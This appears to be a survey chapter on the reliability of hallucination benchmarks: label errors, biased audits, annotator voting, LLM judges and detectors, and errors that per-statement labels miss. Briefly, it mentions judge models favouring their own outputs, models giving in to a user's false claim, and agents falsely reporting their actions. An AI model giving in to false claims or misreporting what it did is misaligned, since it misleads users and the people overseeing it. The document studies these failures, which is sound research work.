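An audit that rechecks only the labels that models disagree with will miss any wrong label that all the models accept. The image benchmark ImageNet gives an idea of how many errors such an audit can miss, because people have relabelled all 50,000 of its validation images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels and found that 11.1% of the original ones were wrong. One standard classifier disagreed with the original label on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those labels were wrong. An audit of only those images would therefore find about 63% of the wrong labels (0.25 × 0.28 / 0.111).

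Selecting cases for inspection more strictly finds fewer errors, but a larger share of the inspected labels turn out to be wrong. When all 66 classifiers in one group disagreed with an image's label, the label was wrong 61% of the time, but these cases made up only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. The proportions for text may differ, but the same effect applies to the 34% that Seo and colleagues found among inspected cases.

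Benchmark builders who keep only the questions that models fail may collect wrong reference answers. A question with a wrong reference answer is likely to pass a filter like FACTS Parametric's, so someone has to catch it in a later check.

Auditing only the labels that models disagree with also favours those models. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels are wrong. A detector misjudges 100 statements, and 50 of those have labels with the same mistake. The detector therefore disagrees with 100 labels, of which 50 are wrong. Experts review those 100 without error and correct the 50 wrong ones. The detector now matches 950 labels and scores 95%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

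Detector B also judges 90% of the statements correctly, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's or to the errors in the labels. It matches about 855 of the 950 correct labels and 5 of the 50 that are still wrong, so it scores 86%. The audit has therefore produced a nine-point gap between two equally accurate detectors.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this procedure discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one and retest only the patients for whom the two differ. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically advise against this method because it gives biased estimates.

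Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that had flagged cases, which removes the most direct advantage. But o1 comes from the same developer as two of the four, and R1-Llama and one of the other two are both built on Llama models. If related models make the same mistakes, the corrected labels still slightly favour o1 and R1-Llama. MiniCheck has a weaker link to the four, because one of them generated training examples for it.

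*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 and PaLM 2 to dispute labels in four of the datasets in *TRUE*, and experts settled the disputes. The paper then included both models in its ranking of nine detectors. With the new labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first and PaLM 2 from sixth to third. Some of that rise comes from ranking the same models that flagged the labels, but Llama 3, which flagged none, also improved, with its ROC-AUC going from 0.75 to 0.86.

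DeBERTa, a small model that Nahum and colleagues had fine-tuned on other examples from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth. It had probably learned the datasets' mistakes. Among the mislabelled test cases, 58% were in fact consistent with their source, but DeBERTa classified only 36% as consistent.

### Missed errors and false accusations

Human annotators can miss errors or mark correct text as wrong. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) reports an early check for missed errors in 101 news summaries that AggreFact labelled consistent but GPT-4 judged inconsistent. An annotator read GPT-4's explanations and found that 80 of them identified at least one real error. Laban and colleagues concluded that at least 6% of the benchmark was mislabelled. The true figure was probably higher, since they didn't check for summaries wrongly labelled inconsistent.

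*SHAM-Bench* offers evidence on how often annotators mark errors where there are none. Its annotators marked 10,066 spans, and a prompted GPT-5-mini flagged at least part of 7,542 of them. GPT-5.4 then classified the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely and attributed 64% of them to labelling errors. That is about 1,600 spans, or 16% of all those marked.

This figure is much weaker evidence than the others because nobody checked GPT-5.4's sorting by hand, and the benchmark's builders call it approximate. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same developer as the detector, so the two may misread the same passages. The builders did no quality control on the labels they pooled, but they believe the ranking of detectors holds anyway. Seo and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that, at least for detectors with scores as close as those of the benchmark's top two.

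The audit by Seo and colleagues covered both kinds of mistake. Judging by its published totals, most of the corrections (at least 69 of 117) changed "unsupported" to "supported". The prompt may have encouraged this, because it instructed the models to count a statement as supported if the document strongly implied it. Models following that rule will mostly dispute labels from annotators who followed a stricter one.

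### Do the model's reasons sway people?

In another audit, most corrections went in the opposite direction. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of labelled news summaries from *TRUE*. Each model gave a reason for its verdict and quoted the first unsupported span it found, if any. When the models and the human label didn't all agree, two authors decided the case, working separately at first. They could see the original label and both models' reasons and spans.

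| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in the set | 235 | 1,600 |
| Disputed cases reviewed | All 41 | First 100 of 242 |
| Labels changed to "hallucinated" | 16 | 56 |
| Labels changed to "consistent" | 6 | 22 |
| Labels kept | 19 | 22 |

The adjudicators overturned 54% of the disputed labels in QAGS-C and 78% in SummEval. With the new QAGS-C labels, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%, which widened Gemini's lead from 1.7 to 6 percentage points.

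This design can't show whether the reasons swayed the adjudicators, because nobody judged the same cases without seeing the reasons. Atasoy and colleagues think such reasons can influence decisions. The adjudicators didn't simply defer to the models. When GPT-5 Mini alone classified a summary as consistent, they agreed with that classification in only 1 of 19 cases across both sets. But when one or both models flagged an error in a summary labelled consistent, the adjudicators agreed in 72 of 78 cases.

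The quoted spans could explain this pattern in two ways. They may have helped the adjudicators find real errors that the first annotators overlooked. They may also have made harmless phrases look suspicious, especially as the adjudicators applied their own ideas of what a hallucination is instead of the original guidelines. The models also influenced the tie-break. If the two people still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes decided the label, and two of those votes came from the models.

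Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding both the original label and the models' verdicts from their two experts. Even with this blind review, the experts overturned about 46% of the disputed labels. That is a smaller share than in either of Atasoy and colleagues' sets, where seeing the reasons may have influenced the reviewers, but the datasets and models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

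A better test would show the models' reasons to one randomly chosen group of adjudicators and hide them from another. It would also include some plausible but wrong reasons, to measure how often adjudicators accept them.

### Majority votes and discussion

Most benchmarks settle disagreements by majority vote, which works well if mistakes are random. But people are more likely to miss a real error than to mark one that isn't there. When the experts in Nahum et al. discussed their disagreements, 69% of the labels they changed went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had noticed something the other had missed. A majority vote among three people can therefore reject a real error that only the most careful reader noticed.

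Suppose three annotators each independently notice a particular subtle error 40% of the time. A majority of them will catch it 35% of the time, less often than one annotator working alone. Marking the text as wrong after a single objection raises the rate to 78%, but also marks more correct texts as wrong. If each annotator wrongly objects to 5% of correct texts, majority voting rejects under 1% of them, while the single-objection rule rejects 14%.

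*TRUE* uses both unanimous and majority rules, and its final labels don't show which one was applied. A SummEval summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top score, while a QAGS-C sentence counts as consistent if two of three annotators judged it so.

Discussion avoids the weakness of voting because a person who found an error can show it to the others. In Nahum and colleagues' study, it raised agreement between two experts from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.85. But discussion takes expert time, and a confident person may persuade a colleague to change a correct label. Only the 0.49 measures how similarly the experts judged on their own, because the 0.85 reflects decisions they reached together.

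### Keeping the disagreement

Even after discussion, a few of those cases remained unresolved. A benchmark can remove such cases, give them a separate label or publish every annotator's vote. Seo and colleagues moved their 159 ambiguous cases into a separate set called GrayFacts. The two best detectors in their ranking agreed on 85.3% of the cleaned cases but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones, so the ambiguous cases are harder for models too.

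Removing disputed statements makes scores easier to interpret, but users will still encounter them. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests of how detectors handle ambiguity. Publishing all the votes would let testers give detectors partial credit on statements that divided annotators, or at least report results on them separately. Annotators also need to record their reasons, because a split vote can mean that the statement is ambiguous or that one annotator overlooked something.

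Laban and colleagues tried to prevent disputes in their own benchmark, SummEdits. One annotator reads a document and confirms that a short summary of it is flawless. A language model or a person then makes many small edits to the summary, and the same annotator labels each edited version consistent, inconsistent or borderline. Checking one changed phrase is much easier than checking a whole summary, and Laban and colleagues estimate agreement at about 0.9. The drawback is that the errors are inserted rather than naturally occurring.

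### What high agreement proves

All four datasets that Nahum and colleagues audited came with respectable agreement figures. The table compares those figures with the share of labels the researchers found wrong in a sample of 160 from each dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement reported by its builders | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (Maynez and colleagues' summaries) | 0.70 (Fleiss' kappa) | 16.9% |
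| BEGIN (dialogue) | 0.70 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 0.71 (Fleiss' kappa) | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 94.7% of labels match the majority | 6.2% |

Three datasets have almost the same agreement, but one has more than twice the error rate of another. The error rates are probably too low, since the experts reviewed only the labels that differed from the models' labels. Some of the "errors" may also come from a change in labeling criteria. For BEGIN and MNBM, *TRUE* had reduced more detailed annotations to two labels, and the experts judged those labels by their own reading of consistency.

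Annotators can agree on a wrong label, for example when they all read quickly and miss the same error. Nahum and colleagues also hired online workers with few qualifications and had three of them label each of 400 examples. Of the examples that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original labels and the audit.

Low agreement is easier to interpret, because two people who give opposite labels can't both be right under the same rule. The final labels can still be useful, since annotators who agree can be right more often than one working alone, as in TRIVIA+. To measure how accurate the final labels are, a benchmark's builders need people to recheck a random sample, including undisputed labels, without seeing the original label or any model's verdict.

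## Language models as labellers and error detectors

Developers use software to find errors in model output, and benchmark builders often use such software to produce labels. The common detectors are small trained checkers, prompted judge models, and methods that compare several answers to the same question.

### Small trained checkers

An entailment classifier receives two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. It works best on short texts, but a source can run to thousands of words. AlignScore, a checker with 355 million parameters, therefore splits the output into sentences and the source into chunks, scores every sentence against every chunk, and combines the scores, as *SHAM-Bench* explains. Sentences with low scores are likely errors, but a supported sentence could also score low if its evidence is split between two chunks.

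MiniCheck receives a document and a sentence and predicts whether the document supports the sentence. Some of its training documents spread the evidence for a claim over several sentences. For others, software summarises a real document and then deletes sentences from it, so that the document no longer supports the summary. The summary's wording stays the same, so the checker can't learn to recognise errors by their style. According to Seo and colleagues, the version with 7 billion parameters learned from 21,000 examples written by a larger model and 14,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

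Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an 8-billion-parameter checker that also explains its verdicts. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for labelled examples. They then dropped an example if its verdict didn't match the label, if its explanation didn't make an untrained Llama model more confident of the right label, or if the example helped that model with too few other cases. This cut the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000.

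After fine-tuning on examples of this kind, FaithLens was trained with reinforcement learning. It generated several explanations and verdicts for each claim, and each attempt earned one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led the untrained Llama model to the correct verdict. An explanation that only stated the verdict could also earn the last point, so the reward doesn't guarantee sound reasons.

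On 12 datasets with labels corrected by Seo and colleagues, FaithLens had an average macro F1 of 86.4, compared with 86.1 for a prompted GPT-5.2, 80.7 for MiniCheck and 75.6 for AlignScore. With about 1,200 test examples, the lead over GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance. Checking these examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

### Prompted judge models

A judge model needs instructions but no special training. Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a source, a question and an answer, and told it to reject the answer if any factual claim went beyond what the source stated or reasonably implied. The model reasoned step by step, then gave one of two verdicts.

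Jacovi and colleagues also tried prompts that make the judge label a response sentence by sentence. In one prompt's example, apples are red and bananas are yellow, according to the source. The judge should label "Bananas are green" as contradictory and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" as unsupported, and note that "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. It gives a short reason for each label and quotes the source where it can.

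The prompt can greatly affect how many unfaithful responses a language model detects. With one of the seven prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tested, GPT-4o labelled 98% of the unfaithful responses as faithful, yet its accuracy was 83.7% because most responses in the sample were faithful. With the sentence-by-sentence prompt, it mislabelled only 32% of the unfaithful responses, but its accuracy fell to 80.5% because it mislabelled more of the faithful ones. Jacovi and colleagues therefore chose prompts by macro F1 instead of accuracy.

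### Comparing several answers

SelfCheckGPT checks a model's answer without a source by comparing it with several new answers to the same question. Like the filter that selected HaluEval's natural responses, it assumes that a model's answers vary more when the model is making something up. In the version that Chen and colleagues used, an entailment classifier estimates how likely each new answer is to contradict a sentence in the original.

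Suppose the original answer places the River Yarra in Sydney, and three new answers name Melbourne, Melbourne and Sydney. The classifier's probabilities of contradiction might be 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. Their average, 0.65, is the sentence's suspicion score. If all three new answers had named Sydney, the score would have been only 0.05, so the method can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently.

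Chen and colleagues generated the new answers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a small GPT-4 model, but Gemma and Mixtral had written many of the original answers. In those cases, a high score shows only that another model would answer differently, not that the original model was uncertain.

### Results on SHAM-Bench

*SHAM-Bench* compares seven detectors by their average score across six equally weighted tasks. A prompted GPT-5-mini leads at sentence level with an F1 of 0.691. Two detectors trained on RAGTruth follow at 0.638, then MiniCheck at 0.632 and AlignScore at 0.595. GPT-5-mini scores lower at span level, 0.498, partly because it marks different words from the annotators. On average, its spans are 23 words longer than the human ones when they are too long and 31 words shorter when they are too short.

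The trained detectors do well on data similar to their training data and much worse on other data. The table shows span F1 for two detectors trained on RAGTruth (a Llama 2 model and LettuceDetect), one trained on PsiloQA, and two prompted models.

| Test data | Llama 2 | LettuceDetect | PsiloQA | GPT-5-mini | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.072 | 0.603 | 0.670 |
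| RAGTruth, summaries | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.053 | 0.541 | 0.592 |
| RAGTruth, business overviews | 0.654 | 0.614 | 0.089 | 0.528 | 0.346 |
| FaithBench | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.225 | 0.387 | 0.251 |
| Older news summaries | 0.357 | 0.559 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.409 |
| FAVABench | 0.327 | 0.242 | 0.210 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Mu-SHROOM | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.556 | 0.642 | 0.532 |

Some of the high scores on RAGTruth come from the way the benchmark calculates F1. It averages F1 over examples and, apparently from its results, gives a detector a score of 1 for flagging nothing in an error-free example. Judging by the precision, recall and accuracy that Chen and colleagues publish, about 18% of the answers in RAGTruth's question-answering test set contain an error. A program that never flagged anything would therefore score about 0.82 on this set, close to the Llama 2 detector's 0.865 and far above GPT-5-mini's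 0.603. The Olmo model in the table rarely flags anything, and it also beats GPT-5-mini on these questions.

A trained detector seems to learn how often to flag as well as what to flag. The Llama 2 detector was trained on summaries with few errors, and it flags too little on datasets where errors are common. About 96% of the examples in PsiloQA's training set contain errors, and the detector trained on it flags far too much on RAGTruth. But the Llama 2 detector also learned something about the errors themselves from training on RAGTruth, since it beats GPT-5-mini on the business overviews, where Olmo, which flagged little, scored only 0.346.

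The Llama 2 detector's narrow overall lead on spans depends on RAGTruth, which supplies all the data for two of the six tasks. On the other four tasks, it averages 0.397 and GPT-5-mini averages 0.464. Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar formats. AlignScore's sentence F1 falls to 0.290 on the business overviews, probably because its training didn't include database records as sources.

Prompted models do better when they can reason before answering. Reasoning raised span F1 from 0.425 to 0.498 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.298 to 0.442 for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B often marked errors in error-free text.

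GPT-5-mini missed 2,524 spans entirely. As described earlier, GPT-5.4 attributed most of these misses to labelling errors and sorted nearly all the rest into four types of genuine error.

| Type of missed error | Share of missed spans | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 14% | Turned a single example into a general rule, or made a claim stronger than the source did |
| Unsupported detail | 11% | Added a specific fact, such as calling a restaurant "casual" when that field was blank |
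| Misattribution | 7% | Applied a fact about one person or thing to another |
| Subjective language | 3% | Added praise such as "cozy" |

If GPT-5.4 sorted the spans correctly, about 900 were genuine misses, or 11% of all the genuine errors that annotators marked. Overgeneralisation is probably hard to detect because most of the sentence matches the source. A detector has to identify a change such as "some" becoming "most", rather than look for a name or number that doesn't appear in the source.

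### Long sources

Long sources make detection harder. Chen and colleagues grouped the TRIVIA+ results by the number of characters in the source.

| Detector | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| The same, with three examples in the prompt | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
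| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

The plain judge's F1 is steady on sources up to 5,000 characters and then falls by about 0.1, while the other detectors' scores fall further. At TRIVIA+'s overall error rate of 35%, a program that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.52, so SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model may do no better than that on long sources. The fine-tuned model was at a particular disadvantage there because Chen and colleagues left the longest 16% of examples out of its training data.

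Length may not explain the whole drop. F1 also depends on how common errors are, which may vary with source length. Human annotators probably make more mistakes on long sources, and a detector loses points whenever it disagrees with a wrong label.

### When a judge supplies the gold labels

Benchmark builders who can't afford human annotation sometimes treat a judge model's verdicts as gold labels. To see how this affects detectors' scores, Chen and colleagues labelled TRIVIA+ both by hand and with a judge, then scored the same detectors against each set of labels. The judge's labels were 74.9% accurate.

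| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, judge's labels | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a machine-improved prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.763 | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 72.7% | 68.5% |

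The first detector appears to be nearly the same system as the judge that supplied the labels. Chen and colleagues don't name that judge, but it used the same basic prompt as their plain Claude detector and had the same accuracy. Adding three examples to the prompt left most of its verdicts unchanged. The accuracy figures imply that the detector repeated about 88% of the judge's mistakes, and these count as correct when the detector is scored against the judge's labels. The score of 0.929 therefore mainly measures how closely the detector resembles the judge.

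F1 also rose for the other two detectors, but their accuracy fell. The judge labelled about 47% of answers as errors, while the human annotators found errors in 35%, and a higher share of errors tends to raise F1. SelfCheckGPT has the highest accuracy of the four against human labels but is 18 points behind the first detector against the judge's labels, so a developer using only the judge's labels would pick the wrong system.

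Random mistakes in the labels don't have this effect. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, all four detectors had F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.62. Using a judge's labels also does less harm in training than in testing. When tested against human labels, the Mistral model scored 0.643 after training on the judge's labels and 0.663 after training on human labels.

### Showing the judge human-labelled examples

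Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tried to make model judges more accurate by showing them human labels for similar text. Their method, FaithJudge, uses FaithBench, which has ten human-labelled summaries of each passage. When the model judges one summary, it sees the other nine, with the spans that people marked and the label for each span.

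With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on summaries that annotators had found either clearly wrong or fully supported. Without the examples in its prompt, the same model reached at most 68.8%. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 clearly wrong summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 supported ones. It flagged about half of the less clear cases. When these also count as errors, its balanced accuracy is 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the FACTS Grounding prompt.

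FaithJudge was also more accurate at ranking the ten models that wrote the summaries. It put 39 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the human labels, compared with 29 for an earlier small detector from the same company, Vectara.

The main drawback of FaithJudge is that it needs human labels for other answers to the same source. It can test a new model on old passages, but it can't check a summary of a document that nobody has annotated. Some of the improvement may come from FaithJudge copying the annotators' habits, since the same group labelled both the examples and the test cases. Tamber and colleagues found some mistakes in those labels.

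Examples from other sources give mixed results. Seo and colleagues wrote nine examples for their prompt and found that they helped 11 of 12 models, while the three that Chen and colleagues used made almost no difference. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that a judge becomes more lenient when the labels in its examples are heavily skewed towards acceptance, but doesn't become stricter when they are skewed towards rejection. FaithJudge might therefore be too lenient on passages that most models summarised correctly.

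### Several judges and a human check

In the first version of FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, which is one reason to use several judges.

Hiding the writer's name may help, but probably isn't enough. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list. The models' preference for their own sets disappeared when they didn't know who had picked them. Telling a judge that a set was its own raised the score, even when this was untrue. But unlike ordinary responses, these sets had no writing style for a judge to recognise.

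Judges also differ in strictness. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the models labelled 31, 52 and 71 of them unfaithful. Gemini 2.0 Flash itself gave the lowest count, but it was also the most lenient judge of the other two models' responses. A majority vote of the three was more accurate than o3-mini alone on three of four datasets, by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points.

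Averaging can't correct mistakes that the judges share, so benchmark builders also need to compare the judges' verdicts with human labels. For the second version of FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues made this comparison on 320 responses, which people had labelled as 252 faithful and 68 unfaithful. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Judge | Unfaithful responses caught | Faithful responses rejected | Accuracy | Share passed |
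|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chosen) | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 75.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 (chosen) | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 71.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the original prompt | 10 of 68 | 3 of 252 | 80.9% | 95.9% |
| A program that passes everything | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 | 78.8% | 100% |

Both chosen judges are less accurate than a program that labels everything faithful, but Cheng and colleagues chose them by macro F1, which was about 65 for each. On the unfaithful class alone, F1 was only 46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 50 for GPT-5. These figures may be slightly too high, because Cheng and colleagues used the same 320 responses to choose among 13 combinations of judge and prompt.

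On average, the two judges pass 78% of faithful responses and 42% of unfaithful ones. If these rates held for every model, a model that was always faithful would score 78% on the leaderboard and one that never was would score 42%. A 5-point gap in scores would then mean a gap of about 14 points in the share of responses that are faithful. However, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29.3%, well below that minimum. Some of its responses may have failed for not addressing the request, but the judges' error rates probably also differ between models. Testers would need a human-labelled sample for each model to correct the scores properly.

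Cheng and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge for FACTS Parametric, which has short answers, to keep the benchmark simple. A panel of three different models produced the same ranking. This agreement supports using a single judge, but it doesn't show that either method grades correctly.

### Stronger judges

The best recent results come from the study of reference answers by Valjakka and colleagues (October 2026). When prompted to accept true additions, Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the main human annotator on 112 of 900 answers (12%), and GPT-5.4 on 123 (14%). A second human annotator disagreed with the main one on 10% of a smaller sample, so these judges agreed with the main annotator almost as often as another person did. Claude's disagreements were split almost evenly between answers that only Claude flagged (54) and answers that only the annotator flagged (58).

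Those judges had an easier task than the ones in FACTS Grounding because they had a short reference answer for each question instead of a long document. *SHAM-Bench*, which appeared in the same month, covers long answers and marked spans, but the strongest detector it tests is GPT-5-mini. Larger models would probably score higher.

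## Errors that statement-by-statement labels miss

An answer can mislead the reader even when each of its statements passes a check. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), physicians reviewed a model's explanation of a cancer patient's laboratory results. The model didn't mention the patient's very high lactate level, a critical sign that tissue is short of oxygen. Annotators who label each sentence can't record this omission because there is no sentence to mark.

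Statement-by-statement labels miss some errors because no label on a single statement can express them. Others could be labeled, but current datasets lack the evidence or the kind of text annotators would need.

| Error | Usual labels on the single statements | What a test must add | Can one statement's label record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading omission | True | A list of what the answer should contain | No |
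| Facts about two people merged into one | Supported | Which statements readers will link to the same person | No |
| False order or cause | True | The real order and causes of events | Only if the text states the order or cause |
| Faulty reasoning | True for the premises | Whether the conclusion follows | Only if the conclusion is false |
| Invented or irrelevant citation | True | The cited page | Yes |
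| Giving in to a user's false claim | True at first, false later | The whole conversation | Only the false statement, not the change |
| Answers that vary between askings | True or false, depending on the day | Repeated questions | No |
| Misplaced confidence | True or false | Stated confidence across many answers | No |
| False report by an agent | Not enough evidence | A record of the agent's actions | Yes |

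### Omissions that mislead

To detect an omission, a benchmark needs a list of what a good answer contains. GAMUT provides such lists for 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. In one example from *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026), the photograph shows a plate of jollof rice, and the user asks what the dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. A language model searched the web and drafted each list, and human annotators checked and revised it.

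The average list has 15 checks in three tiers of importance. Some checks leave the model a choice, such as naming at least two of seven suitable dishes. If the answer describes a process, the list has one check for each step and another for their order.

A judge model decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with these four verdicts, the score for a tier is

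tier score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

Suppose a tier has six checks. An answer that meets three and misses three scores 3/6, or 0.50, although its precision could be 100%. If it instead meets three, misses two and contradicts one, its score falls to (3 − 2)/(3 + 2 + 2), or 0.14. The overall score weights the three tiers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Every model missed at least four times as many checks as it contradicted. However, a false statement on a subject that the checks don't cover apparently doesn't lower a model's score, so omissions don't necessarily outnumber false statements by the same margin.

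Some omissions also occur because the model fails to recognise the object in the photograph. When the question named the object, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the lists, and Gemini models took three of the top four places. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues found the same ranking when Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Gemini as the judge. This is good evidence that the judge was not biased, but the lists could still favour facts that Gemini models tend to mention.

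F1@K, the measure that sets a target number of supported claims, lets a trivial fact make up for a missing vital one. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) avoids this with importance-weighted recall. Its software retrieves documents about the question and extracts a list of facts. A judge model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The fact's weight is the sum of the two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

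weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered / total weight of all the facts

Suppose a user asks about a sleeping tablet, and the relevant facts are the danger of taking it with alcohol (rated 5 and 5), the usual dose (4 and 3) and the year it was approved (2 and 1). Their weights are 2, 1.25 and 0.25. An answer that omits only the alcohol warning has a plain recall of 67% but a weighted recall of 1.5/3.5, or 43%.

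Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, and that they cover the few most important facts better than the full set. The first conclusion holds for two of their three sets of prompts, but on the third, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The scores for biographies are also suspiciously low, with precision of only 6% to 14%. In Min and colleagues' human-checked biographies, 43% to 71% of claims were supported. The retrieved documents were probably too limited to confirm many true claims, and the lists of facts used to measure recall came from those same documents.

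A low recall score also doesn't show that a reader was misled. Leaving the history out of an answer about jollof rice only makes the answer shorter. But an answer that says patients pay for prescriptions in the UK would mislead someone in Wales, where prescriptions are free. A search would find official pages about the charge in England, so an annotator could easily label the statement "supported". *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that several chatbots gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

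A test for misleading omissions could show someone only the model's answer and then ask a question that depends on the missing caveat. If the answer left out the words "in England", for example, the question could be whether a patient in Cardiff has to pay. A wrong reply would show that the omission matters. An annotator could also label the model's statement false, but only by reading it as a claim about the whole UK.

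### Facts about two people with the same name

In *FActScore*, each claim passes if Wikipedia supports it. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows how a false biography can get a perfect score under this rule. A Llama 2 model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports each date, so both claims pass even though they describe different men.

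D-FActScore first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks all the group's claims against that page alone. For example, one model wrote a biography of the explorer John Hemming that included another man's physics degree. The biography's FActScore is 100%, but its D-FActScore is 71%.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people with Wikipedia pages. They gave models five Wikipedia passages for each name and asked for a biography. Human annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models.

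| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People the facts belong to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama copied sentences from the passages more closely, which kept each claim accurate, but it was worse at separating the people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

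These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the names were chosen to be ambiguous, so the figures don't show how often current models merge people. Software can estimate D-FActScore, but it misses part of the problem. For Llama, the gap between the two scores was 16.4 points with human annotators and 8.9 with software.

### True events in a false order

A text can also mislead by rearranging true events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence. Each event happened, so a checker that looks up one event at a time finds no error.

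The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 human-written summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and software shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the previous ones. Human annotators checked 200 of the altered summaries and found that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of them at each difficulty level.

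The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order:

degree of shuffling = reversed pairs / all pairs

Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair in ten. This gives a degree of 0.1, which falls in the hardest level (0.05 to 0.15). The easiest level runs from 0.80 to 0.90. The table shows how well several checkers separated correct summaries from altered ones, measured by ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

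| Checker | Unit checked | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole summary | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claim | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o-mini performed above chance when it read the whole summary and at chance when it checked atomic claims. Stronger models would probably do better on whole summaries, but they couldn't do much better on claims that no longer contain any information about order. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose DoveScore, which checks both the individual facts and the sequence of events. It improves on existing claim-level and sentence-level methods by more than 8%.

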